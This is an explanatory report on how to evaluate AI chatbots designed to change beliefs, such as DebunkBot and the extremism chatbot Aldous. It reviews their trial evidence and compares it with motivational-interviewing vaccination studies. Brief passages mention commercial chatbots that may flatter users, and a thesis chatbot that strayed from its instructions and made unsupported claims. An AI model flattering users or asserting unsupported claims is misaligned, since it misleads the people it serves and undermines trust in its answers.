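# Standards of evidence for AI systems built to change people's beliefs

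## What does it mean to test an AI system built to change beliefs?

A belief-change system is an AI system deployed to change what its users believe. Researchers have mostly studied chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, but developers have built others to target fear of vaccines, doubts about climate change, voting choices and extremist ideology. Short trials have found sizeable average effects, and some of these chatbots are already in public use. There is no agreement on how much evidence developers should have to provide before release, or what kind should count.

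The best-known example is DebunkBot. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a version of it on American adults. Each person first describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing. For example, they might write that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. They then answer a second question about what evidence led them to the theory. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses the answers into one sentence stating the person's focal belief, which is the belief the conversation will address. The person rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

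The model then replies to the person's reasons. Its instructions include those reasons, the person's rating, and an order to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory is wrong. The answer to the jet fuel argument, as Rand explained to The Wall Street Journal, is that steel does not have to melt for a tower to fall, because it loses about half its strength well below its melting point. The person objects or asks for more, the model responds, and after three rounds (8.4 minutes on average) the person rates the same sentence again. This kind of exchange is a debunking dialogue. In the 2024 study, these dialogues lowered belief by about a fifth, and the drop was still there two months later.

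### The difference from a general assistant

General assistants such as ChatGPT also contradict their users. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, questioned popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but they were answering questions, and nobody had given them the task of persuading the questioner of a particular view.

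OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the aims of the rules for its models. The first version of those rules, from 2024, went further. Its default behaviours included "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to a commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults, which users and developers can override, though only by explicit instruction. The same model can therefore serve as a general assistant or as a belief-change system, depending on the purpose its operator gives it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish applications whose makers want persuasive output from chatbots that persuade without being designed to.

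A system built to change beliefs does not necessarily change them more than one built to inform. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model in one condition to inform people and not to persuade them. Belief fell by 11.6 points, against 10.9 under the usual persuasive instruction. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so a smaller gap may exist, but an assistant that supplies relevant facts seems able to shift a belief about as much as one told to persuade. This makes it harder to justify strict rules for belief-change systems and none for assistants.

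Purpose still matters because the operator of a belief-change system has chosen which belief to challenge and in which direction to move it, and counts a changed mind as a success. That amounts to a claim about what the system does to people, which others can test and hold the operator to. With an assistant, the direction is harder to identify. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that commercial models mostly give good information about conspiracy theories but are also meant to produce answers that users like, which leaves it unclear how often they will correct people and how often they will flatter them.

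### Who would deploy one

DebunkBot is a free public website that was first used by researchers. Tech & Learning's *DebunkBot* describes a period when the site was also a research survey for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and visitors had to answer several questions before the discussion began. Teachers have since used it in lessons on critical thinking, according to Bittel's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. Its makers' list of studies, *Human-AI dialogue research*, links to sister bots on climate change and on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). The makers have also built versions for the social network Bluesky that check a post when somebody tags them, and they plan versions for X and Facebook. This is a different kind of deployment, because a person whose post gets such a reply has not asked for a conversation, while visitors to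 the website have chosen to be there.

Health services have a use for the technology. The Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?* describes an experiment with a scripted Facebook chatbot for people in Kenya and Nigeria who had not had a Covid-19 vaccine, and mentions vaccine chatbots in China and Hong Kong. Political campaigns are further along. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that companies now sell bots that text voters in a candidate's voice, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* found that a growing number of US campaigns use chatbots to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. One Republican operative quoted in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) expects AI agents to phone voters next. Advocacy groups are also interested. The ADL, an American organisation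 that fights antisemitism, supported the trial in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

Platforms and states deal with the hardest audiences. In April 2026 Kaye reported for Reuters that the New Zealand firm ThroughLine was developing a chatbot for people who show signs of violent extremism on services such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use ThroughLine to direct users in crisis to helplines. The extremism tool was in testing, with no release date. Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, describes Aldous, a similar chatbot from the company Mythos Labs that was already available to users in 2025. That year, 52 former terrorists in rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia and the Philippines could talk to it over WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The company wants to take it to other regions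 in partnership with local authorities.

### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a hundred believers rate their focal belief at 80 on average, talk to a chatbot, and then rate it at 70. Some of that drop may have happened without the chatbot. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and a study that admits only people with high ratings will include some whose ratings were unusually high that day. Those people will tend to give a lower number next time whether or not they talk to a chatbot, an effect called regression to the mean. Writing out one's reasons for a belief may also raise some doubt about it.

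Researchers add a control arm to find out what would have happened without the treatment. Another hundred believers, also starting at 80, go through the same steps but have a conversation about an unrelated topic. If they end at 77, three of the ten points would have been lost anyway, and the treatment accounts for the other seven.

The subtraction is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. If the believers had picked their own conversation, those who already had some doubts might have chosen the debate and the committed might have avoided it. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure. Some imbalance will remain by chance, and statistical tests estimate how large an effect chance alone could produce. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of participants to the debunking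 dialogue and 40% to a chat about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. The second experiment in the 2026 follow-up used the same three control topics. The debunking group's average fell from 80.5 to 65.9, while the control group's fell by 1.4 points, so very little of the debunking group's drop would have happened without the dialogue.

The effect size is the difference between the groups. Researchers can report it in points on the scale, as above, or divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The result, written *d*, allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but it depends on which standard deviation is used. In one group in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the dialogue and 24.6 after it, partly because only people at 50 or above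 could take part, so their first ratings were bunched in the top half of the scale. The invented seven-point effect would give a *d* of 0.45 with the first standard deviation and 0.28 with the second.

Attrition, the loss of participants before the final rating, can bias a comparison that began fairly. Suppose twenty of the hundred people in the chatbot group do not change their beliefs at all and leave before the second rating, while everyone in the control group stays. The remaining eighty show an average fall of 12.5 points, so the effect appears to be 9.5 points instead of 7. A similar bias was possible in the second experiment of the 2026 follow-up, where 5.1% of people left during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4% of controls. Costello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting everyone who left as unchanged, and the estimate shrank only slightly.

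The last safeguard is preregistration, a public record of the hypotheses, exclusions and planned analyses, made before the researchers see the data. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find a striking difference somewhere, and may be tempted to present it as what they were looking for all along. In the same experiment, debunking worked better on women than on men by 8.3 points, a gap that chance would rarely produce in a single planned comparison. But this was one of many unplanned comparisons, and the team's three other experiments showed no such gap. The paper labels all analyses that were not preregistered as post hoc, so readers can discount them.

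### Efficacy, effectiveness and the decision to release

A trial of this kind measures efficacy, the effect in a controlled study, but whoever releases the system needs to know its effectiveness, the effect in ordinary use. *The efficacy and effectiveness of counter-extremism interventions*, by Roozenbeck, van der Linden and Lavie-Driver, gives several reasons why efficacy may not lead to effectiveness. Some people refuse to take part, and researchers know little about why. Effects may be modest and limited to small fractions of the relevant audience, results from one part of the world may not hold in another, and an intervention may have unintended consequences.

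Each step from trial to public use can change the result. Of the 2,082 people who entered the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 903 remained in the analysis. The researchers had good grounds for the exclusions, many of which removed people with no conspiracy belief to treat, but the largest group, 483 people, was excluded for using a mobile device. Aldous and the campaign bots reach people through messaging apps and texts, so mostly on phones. The system may also change. DebunkBot ran on GPT-4 models in the 2024 study, and the public version had moved to Google's Gemini by the time Bittel wrote about it. The newer model may well argue better, but the 2024 figures do not establish that.

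A system's effect in practice also depends on who uses it. Participants in these trials were paid, and Costello and colleagues thought it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. A partner in one political texting firm told NPR that 5–10% of people reply to its messages. If the invented seven-point effect held for everyone who replied and for nobody else, the average effect across everyone contacted would be between 0.35 and 0.7 points. A campaign might be content with that, since texts are cheap and elections can be close.

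A finding can deserve publication without being enough to justify release. The 2024 study tested whether committed conspiracy believers respond to evidence at all, which influential psychological theories gave reason to doubt. A chat about cats and dogs is a good control for that question. But a health service has to choose between a chatbot and the leaflet it already prints, so it needs a comparison of the two. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which chatbots made hesitant parents more likely to say they would have their children vaccinated against HPV, but no more so than standard written materials did. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior author. The trial would support publishing a paper that shows the chatbot works, but it would also support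 a health service's decision not to buy it.

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI figures cited by the Center for Global Development, and others turn to group chats and social media. Holding back a specialised vaccine chatbot until its trials are complete leaves those people with sources that may not have been tested comparably.

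A standard for release has to cover trial design, outcomes and consent, and Aldous raises questions about all three. In internal data from Mythos Labs, 61% of the former terrorists were at a lower risk level after three months of conversations, and none were at a higher one. Champion reports these figures and calls for independent evaluation, but gives no figures for similar people who went through rehabilitation without the chatbot, so the improvement may be partly due to the rehabilitation programmes or the passage of time. The public cares about whether these people return to violence, which a risk level does not directly measure, and three months is a short time in which to find out. Consent is also a question. The users knew that programme administrators would see everything they wrote, and four in five talked to Aldous anyway, but people in a rehabilitation programme may not feel free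 to refuse what staff offer them.

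## What have trials of AI dialogues against conspiracy beliefs found?

The evidence on conspiracy theories is much firmer than the figures for Aldous, because most of the trials compared the chatbot with a control group. In those trials, one conversation about the theory lowered belief by roughly 8 to 17 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an unrelated conversation did. Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Nearly all participants were paid online survey respondents.

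### The 2024 DebunkBot study

The 2024 study consisted of two experiments on American adults recruited through CloudResearch, which pays people to take part in online research. Its published figures contained errors in screening and data. *Science* issued an expression of concern about these errors in 2026, and the team has since corrected them. According to the revised archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 rated their focal belief both before and after the conversation. After the corrections, the fall in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed results come from the original manuscript, so the corrected values may differ a little. In it, Costello and colleagues put the effect relative to the control arm at 16.8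 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second.

Participants in the first experiment began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as those about the moon landings and the death of Princess Diana, so that the researchers could later see whether a debate about one theory affected belief in others. But reading the list might have led people to endorse a theory they would not otherwise have thought of, so the second experiment left it out. In that experiment, 65% of people described a theory they believed, compared with 72% in the first, and the effect of the debate was smaller, though still large.

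The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after about ten days and after two months. Their belief in the focal theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation at either point. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original rating.

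The dialogue also reduced belief in theories it did not cover, though by less. Average belief in the other theories on the list fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Most people had not believed most of these theories, so there was little belief to reduce. Among theories that participants had rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking dialogue and by 3.3 after the control group's unrelated chat. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, since this analysis included only high initial ratings. The gap between the groups was still 5.3 points two months later.

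In the second experiment, the dialogue made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with other believers. It had no clear effect on their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory, but few had wanted to do that beforehand. These were all stated intentions, and the study did not check whether people acted on them.

A debunking system should also not weaken true beliefs. In 1.2% of cases, or about two dozen people, participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. The dialogue did not significantly lower belief in these conspiracies. The estimated effect was a rise of 6.5 points, which differed significantly from the fall for other theories, but the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran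 from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The result is encouraging, but it comes from far too few people to establish that DebunkBot is safe to use with someone whose conspiracy belief is true.

### Which parts of the dialogue matter

A debunking dialogue combines many things that might persuade someone, including facts, politeness, personal attention and the apparent neutrality of a machine. *Just the Facts* tried to separate their effects. Its first experiment, with 1,290 people, compared the standard dialogue with seven versions that each changed one feature. The second, with 903 people, compared the standard dialogue with a single message and with an unrelated chat.

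| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | Instructions to inform and not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Instructions to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Participant's own evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
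| First | Belief rated before participants wrote out their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | Instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Unrelated chat (control arm) | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, the only version clearly weaker than the standard dialogue was the one in which the model had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning. Its messages still stated that the participant's theory was false, but they relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. 91% of its opening messages included a request to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Its conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment had no control arm, so some of the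 3.8-point fall in belief might have happened without any persuasion.

Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasive strategies. Larger falls in belief were associated with more factual rebuttal and more citing of sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no significant association with the size of the fall. These results are only correlational. Some theories may be easier to refute, for instance, and a model will have more facts to offer against those. The experimental comparison is stronger evidence, and it makes it hard to argue that the chatbot persuades mainly through charm. But it cannot show exactly what changed people's beliefs, because the instruction to avoid facts also removed source citations and precise detail.

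The amount of information seems to matter less. The instruction to be brief halved the word count and cut factual claims by a third, from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of effect. A single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a wide plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is the closest available evidence for bots such as the team's Bluesky versions, which may get to send only one reply. However, participants in the trial had written out their theory and their evidence before they received the message, and people posting on social media have usually written out neither.

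Two of the versions tested whether the drop in belief came from how it was measured. The sentence people rate often contains their evidence, so someone might lower their rating because they now accept that jet fuel did not need to melt steel, yet still think the attacks were an inside job. But belief fell by just as much when the sentence left the evidence out. Whether people gave their first rating before or after writing out their evidence also made no detectable difference, so the writing probably does not shift belief much by itself.

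The version with a warning is especially important for anyone planning to use such a system openly. The standard instructions presented the AI as neutral. When participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the data are compatible with anything from no reduction in the effect to a reduction of about six points, which is more than half of it. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that the warning preserves at least half of the effect. This is good evidence that the intervention still works with disclosure, but it does not rule out that disclosure weakens it.

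The standard dialogue did better in the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, than in the first, which used GPT-4. The newer model may be more persuasive, but participants were not randomly assigned to a model, and the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, only the second recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

### Whether it matters that the debunker is an AI

If facts are mainly what persuade people in these dialogues, the same messages should also persuade people who think a human wrote them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this on 955 people. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. About half the participants had named a conspiracy theory they believed, and the rest had named some other belief that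 most experts reject. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5, and the label made no significant difference to either.

The trial had no control group without a debunking dialogue, so the 10-point fall includes any change that would have happened anyway. Attrition was very high, at 47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the AI group, although the result held when Boissin and colleagues counted the beliefs of everyone who dropped out as unchanged. The deception also only partly worked. In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

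Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a Dutch and German team that shares no authors with the DebunkBot studies, got a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Relative to a control chat about the fire service, belief fell by 7.9 points when the chatbot was labelled as an AI, and by 13.8 points when participants thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. The team had predicted that the AI label would reduce belief more, because they expected people to find a machine less threatening and more neutral.

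Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be more wary of AI when the topic is their health, or that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier trial. Part of the gap may also come from how the team excluded participants. They removed 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, which left that group with its more trusting members. They applied no such filter to the AI-label group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

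Neither trial supports the idea that people change their minds because they defer to a machine. The AI label may even make the dialogues less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a trial on economic misconceptions, likewise found that a chatbot was less convincing to people who saw it as politically biased. Costello and colleagues pooled three of their experiments and found that the effect was about two points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though it was still nearly 11 points among people with low trust.

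### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Many of the theories in these studies are about distant events such as the Kennedy assassination, and people may give them up more easily than beliefs connected to prejudice or party loyalty. In the trial that the ADL supported, Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2024 study, tested a harder case, antisemitic theories. Of the 2,432 Americans they surveyed, 1,224 rated at least one of six such theories as more likely true than not. This group went on to the experiment, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the chatbot.

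The trial had two control groups. One chatted with the AI about working from home. The other had the same chat and then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' view obvious without offering evidence for it, which helped check for demand effects, where participants give the answer they think the researchers want. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the plain chat and by 9.3 points more than the chat with the message. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the arguments. The check is imperfect because several rounds of patient argument may put more pressure on a person to concede something than one short message does.

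The researchers also asked participants how favourably they viewed Jews, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the whole sample, the dialogue made no significant difference. Among the 266 people who started with unfavourable views, ratings rose by 7.3 points more than in the plain control group. The researchers had preregistered a test of whether the effect depended on initial attitudes, but this group was small and was divided among three conditions.

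A follow-up five to six weeks later reached 896 of the participants. The researchers estimated that 49% of the initial effect on belief remained. The treated group's average belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the dialogue and then risen to 70.3, so the group had kept about 80% of its initial drop. The researchers attribute the lower estimate mostly to a fall in the control group's belief over the same period. The 80% figure does not account for that fall, so it overstates the lasting effect. The evidence for a lasting change in attitudes is even weaker. The researchers estimated that 53% of the initial change remained, but a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up found no significant difference among people who had begun with an unfavourable view.

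Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to the information behind each person's claim, and another tailored them to the person's values. Both lowered belief more than an unrelated dialogue or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The two versions did not differ significantly, which fits the finding that the factual content matters most. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers. However, regression to the mean would also produce that pattern, so it is evidence of the chatbot's effect only to the extent that belief fell less among equally strong deniers in the control groups.

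### How far people moved, and who they were

An average fall of 10 or 15 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure or that a few people abandoned their theory. *Just the Facts* reports how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, from thinking their theory was probably true to thinking it was probably false. In the first experiment, 16.5% of those who began above the midpoint crossed it after the standard dialogue. In the second, 23.1% did, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A health service or a platform could reasonably consider that result worth a few minutes of computer time, even though at least three out of four people did not come to reject their theory.

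The dialogues seem to move people less when the theory matters more to them. In the original analysis of the 2024 study, people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview moved by 5.8 points relative to controls, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points for beliefs people rated very important and 14.7 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. The dialogue about antisemitic theories worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in such theories overall. None of these results suggests that committed believers are impossible to reach, but the believers in these studies were people who take surveys. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the dialogues would work on people who attend conspiracy-related events or belong to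 groups organised around a theory.

The samples came from online panels, mostly CloudResearch and Lucid. In *Just the Facts*, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and participants were less religious than the population. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, and relatively few left when they found out, so the results do not come only from people who enjoy having their views challenged. However, participants were paid to stay, which may partly explain why so few left.

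### Tests by other researchers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on nearly every trial described so far, with Ballot and colleagues' the main exception. Rand and colleagues' own list has five studies of conspiracy beliefs, including one on theories about breaking news, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). Most of their trials follow the procedure of the 2024 study, in which participants have one short text conversation and rate their belief again straight after it. The shared procedure makes the studies easy to compare, but a flaw in it would affect all of them. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of results from separate teams using their own methods.

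Other researchers have reported some support for the 2024 results. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said he and his students had reproduced them in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The article gives no sample sizes or effects, so it is hard to judge how closely the results match. Ballot and colleagues' trial is more informative because it had a control arm, a different model and British as well as American participants. Its effect with the AI label was smaller than those in the DebunkBot studies, and 12% of that group crossed the midpoint.

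A less favourable independent study, the University of Maryland thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, found no detectable change in people's views. It also reports difficulty keeping the chatbot to its instructions and stopping it from making unsupported claims. The null result may therefore reflect poor control of the chatbot more than a weakness of debunking dialogues in general, but anyone who builds such a system could have the same difficulty.

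Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that offered no facts and only asked people about their reasons and doubts. Belief fell, but no more than among people who simply wrote down their reasons or reservations, and it did not change significantly among the most conspiracy-minded. The trial had no untreated group, and it selected statements that people had rated between 6 and 10 out of 10, so regression to the mean could account for some or all of the fall. Belief in ordinary claims about food fell by a similar amount, as one would expect if much of the change had little to do with conspiracy theories or chatbots. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that facts drive the effect.

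These trials do not compare the AI dialogue with a conversation with a human expert, or with the articles and leaflets that organisations already use. They also provide little evidence about people who do not speak English, the effects of repeated conversations, or people who have to decide to start a conversation themselves.

In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from people who chose to visit the public DebunkBot site. The site drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Among those whose data he could use, 68% leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain, but without a control arm, he could not tell how much of this the chatbot had caused. About a third of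 the people who finished refused to share their data, and Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to refuse are the ones researchers would most like to study.

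## What do trials of motivational interviewing show about changing minds by conversation?

Motivational interviewing takes almost the opposite approach to DebunkBot. The counsellor avoids arguing and tries to get the person to voice the reasons for change. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed the method for people with alcohol and drug problems, and health services have since used it for diet, exercise, smoking and vaccination. Some of its trials checked what people did months later, whereas the debunking trials mostly recorded what people said they believed.

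### How the method works

Suppose a new mother says she is unsure about vaccinating her baby because she has read about side effects. Many doctors would want to correct her straight away. Arnaud Gagneur, the paediatrician who leads the Quebec research on motivational interviewing, calls this the correcting reflex. In *Le programme EMMIE* (2019), he argues that people who feel unheard, or feel that their freedom to decide is under threat, will treat the conversation as a battle.

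A motivational interviewer begins with an open question, such as what the mother has heard about the vaccines. The interviewer affirms something to her credit, perhaps that she is taking the decision seriously. The interviewer also reflects what she has said by restating it in other words, and may add something she only implied, for example that she wants to protect her son and is afraid the vaccine itself could hurt him. The interviewer summarises the main points, and can also give facts after asking permission.

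If the mother mentions that her cousin's baby once had whooping cough, the counsellor will ask more about that, because it is a reason to vaccinate and it came from her. Practitioners call such statements "change talk", and they call arguments for staying the same "sustain talk". The theory is that people find their own reasons more convincing than a counsellor's, and that pushing them towards one side makes them defend the other.

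In motivational interviewing, the counsellor has a preferred outcome and steers towards it. The method also includes giving people information. Midwives in the French trial described below had a 66-page guide to help them answer parents' questions. This makes the results easier to reconcile with the finding that facts drive AI debunking, but a successful trial does not show whether the conversational style or the information produced the effect.

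### How researchers check that counsellors used it

Researchers testing motivational interviewing need to check fidelity, meaning how closely the sessions followed the method. A counsellor may attend a course on the method and then go back to lecturing patients. If the trial finds no effect, the method may have failed, or the patients may never have received it.

The standard tool for assessing how well a counsellor practises motivational interviewing is a coding manual called the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. A trained coder listens to about 20 minutes of a recorded session and scores the counsellor from 1 to 5 on empathy, on partnership, on drawing out the client's statements in favour of change ("change talk") and on not encouraging statements against it ("sustain talk"). The coder also counts acts such as questions, reflections and attempts to persuade without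 permission. The manual suggests that at least one reflection per question is fair and at least two is good.

The vaccination studies mostly relied on weaker checks of whether interviews followed the method. In the French trial, the midwives took an online course and a two-and-a-half-day workshop, and a specialist then discussed a recorded interview with them during a pilot phase. The trial report gives no fidelity scores for the sessions that followed. It instead cites the mothers' satisfaction, and 96% of those interviewed said the midwife had respected their views. But mothers who received only a leaflet were about as satisfied with it, so satisfaction is a poor measure of fidelity.

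Quebec tested its counsellors' skills with a questionnaire. According to Gagneur's 2019 slides, the average score among 18 counsellors rose from 6.1 before training to 12.4 six months later. This suggests that they learned something, but it does not show what they did with parents.

### The Quebec vaccination studies

The first study, PromoVac, took place at a hospital in Sherbrooke in 2010 and 2011. Research assistants visited mothers in the maternity ward a day or two after the birth and interviewed them for about 20 minutes. *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) compares the children's records in a regional vaccination register. At seven months, 75.9% of the 1,140 children in the interview group had received all the recommended vaccines, compared with 68.6% of 1,249 children whose mothers the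 assistants had not approached.

The difference of 7.3 points is probably too high, because the study was not randomised. Everyone in the interview group had agreed to take part, while the comparison group must have included some mothers who would have refused. Another 203 children had mothers who agreed but then withdrew or were unavailable. When the team counted these children in the interview group, the difference fell to 5.7 points.

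The comparison group also had more newborns who had spent time in the neonatal ward (13.8%, against 4.5% in the interview group) and more with older siblings. In the analysis by Gagneur and colleagues, children with siblings were less likely to be fully vaccinated, and so were those who had been in the neonatal ward. The sibling result conflicts with their suggestion that the difference in siblings might have hidden part of the effect because mothers who already had a child were keener to vaccinate. Adjusting for these and other differences reduced the relative increase in vaccination from 11% to 8%.

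Reassuringly, children whose mothers refused the interview had about the same vaccination rate as the comparison group, but there were only 167 of them, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The benefit also seemed to last. *Améliorer les couvertures vaccinales par l'entretien motivationnel* (Gagneur, 2016) reports a difference of 5.1 points at two years.

The next study, PromovaQ, randomly assigned 2,695 parents at four hospitals to an interview or the usual public health leaflet. Random assignment removed the main weakness of PromoVac, but the trial's main outcome is unclear. In the published protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, Gagneur, Quach and colleagues (2019) list vaccination at seven months as the primary outcome, but their abstract refers to vaccination at age three. In a later paper, *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, Gagneur, Battista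 and colleagues (2019) say they designed the trial to compare vaccination at two years. The team registered the trial in January 2016, almost a year after recruitment ended, so the registration is not a record of what they planned before they began.

PromovaQ's best-known result is a 40% fall in vaccine hesitancy, from an average of 27 to 16 on a 100-point scale. The share of parents who were certain they would vaccinate also rose, from 78% to 90%. Both results come from comparing the interview group's answers before and after the interview. The researchers did not give the leaflet group a second questionnaire because they believed earlier work had shown that a leaflet does not change hesitancy.

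Gagneur's 2016 slides give PromovaQ's vaccination results for only two of the four hospitals. At seven months, 80.0% of 629 children in the interview group were fully vaccinated, compared with 73.8% of 627 in the leaflet group. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly 1.5 to 11 points. At five months, the difference was only 2.3 points and could easily have been chance. The team expected to finish collecting data up to age three in March 2019, but none of the 13 publications listed in Santé publique France's *Stratégie Promovac* (2023) is described as giving PromovaQ's vaccination results. The randomised evidence that these interviews increase vaccination therefore comes largely from partial results in a set of slides.

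Quebec began offering the interviews as a public programme, EMMIE, in January 2018, before the full results were available. The programme first covered 13 maternity wards in six regions. On days when counsellors were working, they approached 94% of parents, and only 1.6% refused. By contrast, most visitors to the DebunkBot website left without finishing a conversation.

The effect of the programme is harder to judge. Gagneur's 2019 slides show that 74.0% of children whose parents had the interview were fully vaccinated at seven months, compared with 68.1% of other children in the same regions. The interview group's rate was 4.9 to 8.5 percentage points higher in four regions, almost the same in Laval, and 3.1 points lower in Montérégie. These groups were not randomised either, so the differences may partly reflect which families the counsellors reached.

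In a better comparison from the same slides, vaccination at three months rose by 2.8 points in the six regions after the programme began and by 0.6 points in twelve regions without it, a net gain of 2.2 points. Some families in the six regions never had an interview, so the effect on those who did may be larger, but a health ministry deciding whether to pay for such a programme also needs to know the gain across the whole population.

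### The French trial

*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in south-eastern France that randomly assigned mothers at two hospitals to a 10–30 minute interview with a midwife or a four-page leaflet. Both groups received a second questionnaire, which PromovaQ's leaflet group did not. The analysis included 733 mothers, most of whom answered both questionnaires on the same day.

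Average hesitancy on a 100-point scale fell from 34.8 to 23.4 in the interview group and from 33.2 to 27.6 in the leaflet group. The researchers estimated the net effect of the interview at 5.8 points, or 5.0 after adjusting for the mothers' characteristics. Nearly half of the interview group's 11.4-point fall would therefore probably have happened with the leaflet. That fall was 33%, similar to the 40% in Quebec. The Quebec figure may include a similar amount of change that the interview didn't cause, but nobody can work out how much without a second questionnaire from Quebec's leaflet group.

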